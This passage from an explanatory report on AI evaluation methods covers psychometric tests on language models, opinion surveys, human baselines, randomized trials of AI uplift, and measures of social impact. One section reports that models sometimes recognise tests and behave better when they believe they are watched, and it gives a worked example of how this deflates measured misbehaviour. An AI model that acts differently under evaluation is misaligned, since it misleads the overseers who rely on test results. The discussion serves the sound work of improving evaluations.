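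Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) states that the profile can predict how models will perform on "any tasks". The evidence covers text questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. An agent that repairs software over several hours discovers many of the task's demands as it works, including some caused by its own earlier mistakes. Ratings of the initial instructions would probably miss these demands. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has few interactive tasks and none that involve images or robots.

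So far, the developers have done most of the checking, by changing the annotator, shuffling the answer options and rating more benchmarks. A co-author of the preprint wrote one of the explainers, *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, and declares the interest. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites other researchers to use the battery and extend the rubrics. A smaller version with 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profiles, so an independent team could run a current model on it fairly cheaply. The team could then predict the model's answers on a new benchmark and check whether the 19 ratings still predict them better than an estimate of how hard each question is.

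## Can tests and survey data made for people be used on AI systems?

Zhou and colleagues had to write and check their rubrics themselves. Many evaluators instead take a finished test or survey from psychology or political science. It comes with items, a scoring key and often norms (scores from a large sample of people, which show whether a new score is high or low). All of these depend on facts about people that may not hold for a language model.

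| Material | What evaluators take over | What it rests on in people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaires | Statements to rate, a scoring key, average human scores | People know their own habits fairly well, and their ratings group into a few traits |
| Values and opinion surveys | Questions and the answers of large samples | Each respondent holds a view, and the sample represents a population |
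| Clinical questionnaires | Lists of symptoms and cut scores | Clinicians have compared people's scores with diagnoses |
| Cognitive tests | Puzzles and a scale with an average of 100 | People who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at others |
| Professional examinations | Questions, a pass mark, percentiles | Candidates have also had training that the exam doesn't test |

Cognitive tests made for people can give misleading results when used on AI systems. *AI Psychometrics* describes a program, presented by Thomas Evans in 1964, that solved geometric analogies from 1940s intelligence tests. People who solve such analogies well are usually good at other kinds of reasoning, which is why psychologists include these problems in intelligence tests. Evans's program could only solve analogies, so an IQ calculated from its answers would have been meaningless.

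### Personality scores from 1,250 invented respondents

More of this research has used personality questionnaires than other human tests. Many psychologists describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5, and the scoring key combines the ratings for each trait.

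Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities. Checking a test's reliability and validity requires many respondents, and a model counts as one at most, so the researchers simulated 1,250 respondents per model. They put a short self-description before each statement, for example that the speaker likes to remodel homes, and combined 50 such descriptions with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each simulated respondent answered 419 items.

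They then applied Campbell and Fiske's approach, using the two questionnaires as different methods. For Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average. That was 0.51 above the correlations between different traits, and the researchers required a gap of 0.40. The model's conscientiousness scores also correlated 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement, much as a psychologist would expect in people. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, failed. For the largest Llama 2 base model, the average correlation for the same trait was 0.00. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, claims reliable and valid measurements only for some models under specific prompts.

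The 1,250 respondents are characters that the model plays, so even convincing answers from them reveal little about the model's own traits. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions showed the same pattern of correlations between scales as the human answers, but the correlations were stronger. A model can therefore pass checks based on correlations by having learned from text which answers go together.

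This is still useful to a company that wants its chatbot to play a part. When Serapio-García and colleagues asked models to show a trait at one of nine levels, the scores closely followed the requested level in 11 of the 12 models tested this way.

In *AI Psychometrics*, researchers gave a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations to 248 people, and 500 times to each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3). The items cover how useful and easy to use the recommendations seem, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. To vary the models' answers, the researchers assigned a random answer to the first question and showed the model all the earlier answers before each new question.

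Most of the validity checks succeeded. Only LLaMA-2 failed the convergent validity check, partly because one item had a loading of 0.48, below the 0.50 threshold. The researchers concluded that the models resembled people, because usefulness and ease of use both went with a stronger intention to buy in every group. But in people, ease of use had about three times the weight of usefulness (0.65 against 0.22), while in all four models usefulness had more weight (0.46 against 0.30 for GPT-4o). A shop that surveyed these models instead of its customers would prioritize usefulness when ease of use matters more to the customers. The consistency between items is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model given its earlier answers can continue the pattern.

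### Respondents who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Psychologists guard against this by mixing statements such as "I worry about things" with reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool", for which agreement lowers the neuroticism score. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the two averages on a scale with midpoint m as:

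average answer to forward items = trait + bias

average answer to reverse-keyed items = (2m − trait) + bias

Suppose two respondents have the same neuroticism, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The first has no bias and answers 3 to everything. The second leans one point towards higher numbers and answers 4 to everything. If the questionnaire has only forward items, the second scores 4 and looks more neurotic than the first. If it has only reverse-keyed items, scoring turns each 4 into a 2 and the second looks calmer. An equal mix gives both the correct score of 3.

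The correlation between the two averages also shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high averages on forward items will have low averages on reverse-keyed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. In this model, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2.

Meyer and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among 20,993 people and among 56 models was due to bias, using answers to the same 300 items. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

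The researchers also used 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which ask for choices between lotteries labelled A and B. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, it was about zero or below. The ten proprietary models had about half the bias of the open ones, but more than twice that of the average person.

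These percentages describe differences between models. If developers have trained their models to behave alike, the models could share a trait that comparing them would barely show. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. A buyer can learn little from such scores about how chatbots differ, whatever the reason for the similarity.

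### Equal ability, different scores

To compare people's scores with a model's, evaluators have to assume measurement invariance, which means that the same level of a trait or ability leads to the same answers in both groups. Psychometricians say that an item that violates this assumption shows differential item functioning.

Suppose a person and a model have the same ability in arithmetic, θ = 1 in item response theory, and take a test of ten questions with discrimination a = 1.5. Eight of the questions are equally hard for both (b = 1), so both have a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The other two also involve counting the letters in a name. Counting letters is easy for people but can be hard for a model that processes text in chunks, so b is −1 for the person and 3 for the model. The person has a 95% chance of answering each of these two correctly, and the model has a 5% chance.

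On average, the person gets 5.9 questions right and the model gets 4.1. An evaluator who scored the model using question difficulties estimated from people's answers would put its ability at about 0.4 instead of 1. Questions can also favour the model, for example if it has memorised the answers.

Analysts look for items that work differently for people and models by comparing people and models that did equally well on the rest of the test. If these people usually pass an item and these models usually fail it, the item is suspect. The method needs results from many models. It also fails if most items favour one group, because equal scores on the rest of the test then do not mean equal ability.

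Analysts usually check questionnaires for invariance with factor analysis, in three steps. The same items must cluster together in both groups, each item must be equally closely related to its trait, and respondents with the same trait level must give the same average answer in both groups. Only then can analysts compare the groups' average scores. Language models have failed the first step. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that the models' answers didn't reproduce the five factors found in people. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* points out that researchers usually have to adjust tests even for different groups of people.

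### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Evaluators who only want to predict what a model will do don't need invariance. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García says his group's method lets people test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. Two studies have made such a comparison for questionnaires, which predicted behaviour poorly in both.

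In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

The questionnaires passed some of the checks. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models' answers changed no more than those of 150 Americans who took both versions. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

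The scores also failed to predict behaviour on the tasks, with correlations that were either weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Some of the mismatch may come from the tasks, since each quality had only one and counting stereotyped words is a rough measure of sexism. Still, someone who used the questionnaire to pick a model for writing references could easily have picked one of the worst.

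*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models' questionnaire answers with the replies they were likely to give to 104 real queries. Each query came with five possible replies. An earlier study had linked many of the replies to particular values or traits by having 681 people fill in questionnaires and rate how closely such replies matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was for each model and used those probabilities to rank the values and traits.

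Two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but these rankings correlated only 0.31 and 0.28 with those from the prewritten replies. For personality traits, the two questionnaires correlated 0.77 with each other, but 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. Prewritten replies are an imperfect standard, but they are much closer to what users see than ratings from 1 to 5.

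### Whose opinions does a model give?

Opinion surveys let evaluators compare a model's answers with those of particular groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Experts chose the survey topics, and Pew recorded how people in different demographic groups answered. Answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. They reproduced the dominant view of certain groups but not the disagreement within them.

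One way to compare a model with a population is KL divergence:

divergence = sum over the answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of people who give an answer and q is the model's probability of giving it. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 85% in country B agree with a statement, and a model has a 90% probability of agreeing. The divergence is 0.31 for A and 0.01 for B, so the model's answers are closer to B's.

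Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), uses this measure to compare Google's PaLM with countries in the World Values Survey. On a question about not wanting homosexuals as neighbours, PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands.

Single questions gave unstable results. When Johnson asked LaMDA, another Google model from 2022, about the importance of family, its answers differed depending on whether the question said "important", "not important" or "unimportant". She therefore averaged over sets of paraphrases and corrected for the model's preference for particular answer options. This makes the measurement steadier, but the average depends on which paraphrases she chose. A survey can also describe a population precisely because its respondents are a sample of it, whereas a model's answer probabilities aren't a sample of any group of people.

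### Diagnoses, percentiles and human baselines

A depression questionnaire usually asks about mood, sleep and appetite. Clinicians compare scores with diagnoses to set a cut score, the point at which people are likely enough to be ill to need a proper examination. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tests language models with anxiety and depression questionnaires in Russian. A model doesn't sleep or eat, and no clinician can diagnose it, so nothing justifies a cut score for it. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more cautious, using seven human scales to elicit responses on different subjects without diagnosing anything.

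In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to well-being, and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Models high on this component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. One model may therefore look more anxious than another partly because it agrees more readily with statements about feelings of any kind. This explains only some of the pattern, since six properties of the items, as rated by people, accounted for only 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items were related to the component.

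A percentile on a professional exam depends on who else took the exam. Suppose a model scores 320 on a licensing exam. If first-time candidates average 300, with a standard deviation of 30, the model outscores about 75% of them. If candidates retaking the exam average 280, with the same spread, it outscores about 91% of them. A developer could truthfully advertise either figure. Neither shows that the model can do the job, because the exam leaves out things its designers could assume human candidates had learned in training.

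Evaluators who want a fair comparison often need to collect a new human baseline. They should recruit the people the claim is about, since a model beating crowdworkers at law questions is weak evidence that it could replace lawyers. People and models should then get the same items, instructions, time and tools, unless the evaluators want to measure the effect of a difference. Matching these conditions is easy to get wrong. Meyer and colleagues note that people in their lottery task saw the options in random order, while the models always saw them in a fixed order.

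Participants also need screening. The Amazon questionnaire study accepted only people who had bought something from Amazon at least twice in the previous three months and dropped those who failed attention checks, which left 248 of 286. Jung and colleagues collected answers from people in the United States because one of their tests was designed for Americans. Their participants took both versions of each test in one session, so memory may have made the answers look more consistent than they were.

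Human baselines have sampling error too. If half of 150 people answer a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Evaluators should also publish the spread of human scores, because a model can beat the average person and still do much worse than the best people.

### When a model recognises a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is studying them, an effect social scientists call reactivity. They may work harder while a researcher watches, or describe themselves more favourably to an interviewer. Language models can show a similar pattern. If a question looks like part of a test, and training has favoured certain answers to such questions, the model becomes more likely to give those answers.

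Questionnaire items often reveal what they measure. Song and colleagues found explicit clues in the wording of established items, and think these clues let models give socially desirable answers. The clues were harder to find in realistic queries. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that this training shifted scores towards desirable traits. This shift is separate from the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, because a respondent who wants to look calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things".

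Models may also have seen the items and their scoring keys during training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

The same problem matters more in safety tests. Developers have reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. How often this happens varies widely with the model and the scenario. Counting these remarks probably misses some cases, because a model can react to signs of a test without writing about them.

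Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, less than half the rate in real conversations. Evaluators can remove clues that a conversation is a test, or check the test results against a sample of real conversations. They can also put the same request in an obvious test format and an ordinary one, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

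### Tests built for machines

Some researchers want to stop adapting human tests and design new ones for AI. Many items on human tests assume the test-taker has a body or a social life, such as "I like to go to parties." Zierahn and colleagues found that the original Big Five items lacked adequate content validity for language models, but that adapted items could reach it. The adapted questionnaire still didn't recover the five human traits, so rewording the items was not enough.

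Meyer and colleagues describe two alternatives. One collects a model's judgements of more than 100,000 words and uses a statistical mixed model to separate the judgements that models share from directional bias and from each model's own pattern. The other presents many paraphrases of a statement, lets the model answer in its own words, and classifies the position it takes. Jung and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the tasks models do for users. They would keep the psychological theory, because it helps designers cover all the parts of a quality such as sexism.

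New tests for AI systems will need the same evidence of validity as human questionnaires, but they lack the decades of research behind those questionnaires. The models may also have no stable traits to measure. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether human questionnaires are wrong for language models or whether the models lack stable dispositions. Johnson goes further and argues that a prompt helps produce the values it seems to reveal, so evaluators should report how answers vary across prompts.

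Evaluators need human materials for some purposes. Researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents have to ask the same questions that people answered, because they claim to reproduce those people's answers. They can check that claim on questions the model is unlikely to have seen, and they should compare the relationships between answers as well as the averages. In the Amazon questionnaire, for example, the models got the direction of both relationships right but their relative importance wrong.

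## How can effects on people and society be measured?

A test of a chatbot, however sound, describes only the chatbot. Its effect on people also depends on how they use it, what their employers or schools do with the results, and what they would have used instead. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of tax questions correctly in a test. People who fill in their own tax forms with it leave out details and misread some replies, and 75% of their forms are correct. Similar people with only a search engine get 70% right. The chatbot's effect on accuracy is:

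effect = average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI = 75% − 70% = 5 percentage points

This calculation doesn't use the 90%. If search engines improved, the effect would shrink even if the chatbot and its test score stayed the same.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI. Researchers can't observe the same person filling in a form for the first time both with and without a chatbot, so they need a comparison group to estimate the counterfactual.

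Some effects also spread beyond the user, and Weidinger and colleagues give misinformation as an example. Evaluators can check a model's factual accuracy from its outputs, but they need studies with people to learn whether anyone believes its false statements, and studies of the wider system to learn how those statements spread. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

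### Finding a comparison

Researchers have several ways to study effects, and each has a typical weakness.

| Method | What researchers do | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Assign people by chance to work with or without AI | The setting may be too short or artificial to represent ordinary use |
| Field experiment | Do the same in a real workplace or school | People in the comparison group may use AI anyway or learn from colleagues who have it |
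| Natural experiment | Compare groups that an outside event happened to treat differently | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Survey | Ask a sample of people or firms | Answers depend on the wording and on who replies |
| Usage data | Analyse records of what people did with AI | The records show use but not what would have happened without it |

As an example of a natural experiment, suppose a company installs an AI tool in its northern offices in March, but a delay keeps it out of the southern offices until September. Between February and June, the northern offices go from 100 reports a week to 120, and the southern ones from 90 to 100. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 20 − 10 = 10 reports a week. This assumes the northern offices would also have gained 10 without the tool, which would be wrong if those offices had hired a better manager in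 April.

Random assignment removes most of these doubts, because chance alone decides who gets the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the rules for such trials from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It groups 33 guidelines under five principles:

- construct validity: the outcome reflects the quality the researchers care about;
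- internal validity: access to the AI, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups;
- external validity: the researchers say which people, tasks and settings the result applies to;
- statistical conclusion validity: the numbers are strong enough to support the conclusion;
- transparency: other people can see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. A perfectly randomized trial with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

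AI creates some unusual problems for internal validity. Suppose AI raises people's success on a task from 50% to 70%, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The comparison group would succeed 55% of the time, and the measured effect would be 15 points instead of 20. Developers may also update the model halfway through the study. The guidelines recommend fixing the model's version, monitoring who uses AI, and assigning whole teams or classes to the same condition when their members are likely to share what they learn.

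*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter statistical threshold for new claims about AI's effects. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05), but the guidelines set the threshold at p < 0.005. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect, which adds to the cost of studies that are already expensive. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better research.

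### A trial with 153 novices

Developers and governments worry that chatbots could help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Models do very well on written biology tests, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that ability helps people in a real laboratory.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked on the same five tasks, without guidance from staff, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

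The design addressed several threats to validity. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to groups, so that both groups started from a similar level. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, for the internet group. Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial started and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They loosened the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended, but still before they knew the groups.

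The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too imprecise to show that AI had no effect.

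The uncertainty is so large because hardly anyone finished the tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The ratio of those predictions, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so the respondents clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were but may have been right about how much AI helps.

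Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A 90% chance would have required more than 400 people in each group.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled evidence from all five tasks, much as the HiBayES software pools results across benchmarks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a registered outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after learning that the main one was uninformative.

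The same caution applies to the best result for a single task. Among everyone assigned to a group, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both p-values are well above 0.005. Excluding people who missed more sessions also undoes some of the randomization, because having AI might affect who stays.

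Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and these results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do better on the task the researchers checked, but this is weak evidence about whether more use helps, because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

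*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template sentence that requires researchers to state the limits of a claim. For this trial it would read roughly, "Among novices in Boston, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone, with a ratio between 0.24 and 2.62, and any claim about other people, tasks or models needs more evidence." The phrase "mid-2025 models" covers a changing set, because participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when the companies released them in August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

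*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial run with volunteers, that formal hypothesis tests make little sense in this setting and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The step-by-step records from the novice trial support part of this argument, since they were more informative than the number of people who finished, five in one group and four in the other. But description alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of happening to get better beginners, so researchers also need a comparison group with enough people in it.

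### Writing more code and releasing slightly more software

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of comparison group. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools, and measured output at several stages, including commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review and merge changes) and releases (packaged versions for users).

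| Outcome | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These are estimates of the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The estimated increase in output is 180% if output is measured in commits, but 30% if it is measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The data don't show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people take time to discover them.

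Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still review it and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows the consequence:

output = (½ × AI part⁻³ + ½ × human part⁻³)^(−1/3)

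If both parts start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the AI part raises output by 24%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%, because the human part hasn't changed.

The developers in this study chose when to start using AI, so the researchers had to rule out other reasons for the increases, such as a busy project starting at the same time. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been equally active over the previous 12 weeks. They took these matches from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The estimates could therefore include other changes between the two years. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI and compared their estimate for autocomplete with field experiments on the same tool.

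Their data miss most software that companies build for internal use, and the researchers can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Studies of coding also disagree about the direction of the effect. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other studies of agents that report gains of 35% to 40%.

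### What counts as using AI

Statistical agencies have to decide what to ask as well as whom. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as writing advertisements or sorting invoices. In November, the bureau changed the question to cover any business function. The share of firms answering yes was 10% in September, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, and 17.3% with the new wording.

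The Federal Reserve (2026) puts growth in adoption under the old wording at 3.9 percentage points over the year before the change, or about a third of a point per month. At that pace, two months would have added less than one point, so the new wording probably accounts for more than six of the seven points. Plotting the two series as one line would show a sudden surge in adoption that did not happen. Asking a random half of the firms each version for a few months would have measured the effect of the new wording directly.

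Both versions of the question are reasonable measures. The old one is closer to measuring whether AI has become part of what a firm makes, and the new one is closer to measuring whether anyone there uses it for work. The old question also had some predictive validity. Early in 2025, roughly 9% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and about that share were using it by midyear.

The measured rate of AI use also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same survey and reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. An economist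 studying jobs would usually want the weighted figure, while someone designing support for small businesses would want the share of firms. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI or whether it benefits.

Usage data avoid some of these problems because they record behaviour. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. That increase is far below the 180% that Demirer and colleagues found for commits, perhaps because the higher figure describes people who adopted the latest tools, including agents that make commits themselves. The 29% estimate depends on how often the classifier mistakes human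 code for AI code, or the reverse.

### Trust and dependence

Firms know whether they have bought an AI tool, but nobody can directly observe how much a person trusts or depends on a chatbot. Heavy use is a poor measure of dependence, since an accountant may use a chatbot all day because her employer requires it. Better evidence would be that she works less well without the chatbot than she did before she started using it, or that she stops checking answers she could easily check. These predicted links between dependence and behavior are part of what Cronbach and Meehl call the construct's nomological network.

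In *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), Dell and Rambachan write about economists who use AI to measure things, for example by having a language model read newspaper articles. Their advice also applies to measuring trust or dependence in chat logs. They divide measurement into discovery (choosing what to measure), construct definition (saying precisely what it means) and observation (applying the definition to the data). A measure of trust should capture the kind of trust that matters to the research question, and not merely reflect something related, such as income.

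Cheap AI labelling makes the choice of definition more important. A researcher can have a model write 20 definitions of dependence and apply each to a million conversations in an afternoon. Under some definitions, dependence will probably appear to be rising, and under others falling, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can reach either conclusion. Dell and Rambachan compare this to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands of versions of the same analysis. They recommend explicitly stating the criteria for a good measure and checking the labels against them.

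Checking a random sample by hand can correct even a badly biased labeller. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected share = AI's share in all the data + (experts' share − AI's share in the checked sample)

Suppose a model labels 12% of 100,000 conversations as showing dependence. Experts read a random 500 of them and find dependence in 9%, while the model labelled 13% of the same 500. The corrected share is 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%. If the model and the experts disagreed on 8% of the 500 conversations, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 percentage points. The correction works only if the sample is random, and it can't fix a bad definition of dependence.

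Asking people directly is simpler. NIST did this in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines tests with fixed prompts, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and field tests in which volunteers use it for an ordinary purpose. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around dietary restrictions, and planning trips.

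After each field test, volunteers rated statements such as "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application" on a four-point scale. They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Annotators separately judged the conversations. NIST (2025) published example results for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Source of the score | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
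|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attempts to make it fail | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field test, volunteers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. Within a column, the sources give very different results. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, which mentioned nut allergies and coeliac disease, yet volunteers saw little risk in it. They may have asked easier questions, or they may have missed an unsuitable ingredient, in which case their trust would be part of the risk.

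In all three examples, the overall score is the highest of the scores for the three kinds of testing, and the field-test score is the simple average of the annotators' and volunteers' scores. These scoring rules are value judgements, and a different rule would rank the risks differently. The field tests also had no comparison group, so they can measure what people thought of an application but not whether it helped them eat or travel better. NIST issued a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

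### Who looks for social impacts

Developers publish little about the social impacts of their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores ran from 0, for no information, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

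Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, so a study that ignored a subject had little chance of entering the sample and scoring 0. Even without the comparison, the developers' average is low, and only about 8% of their reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

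Developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs has also declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. However, the average rose from 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 for those released in the third, although environmental reporting stayed close to zero.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models to find out why there are gaps in evaluations of social effects. One said that companies run these evaluations when they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Some gaps come from a lack of good methods, especially for privacy and working conditions. But developers used to publish figures on energy use and emissions, which suggests that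 many could still do so. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what its labellers were paid unless the developer tells them.

The review covered only whether evaluations were reported, not their quality. It also left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and employment, because these depend on how people use a model after its release. All seven subjects are properties of a model or of how a company built it, so a developer could get a perfect score without showing how its model affects the people who use it.

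## Can evaluation results support forecasts?

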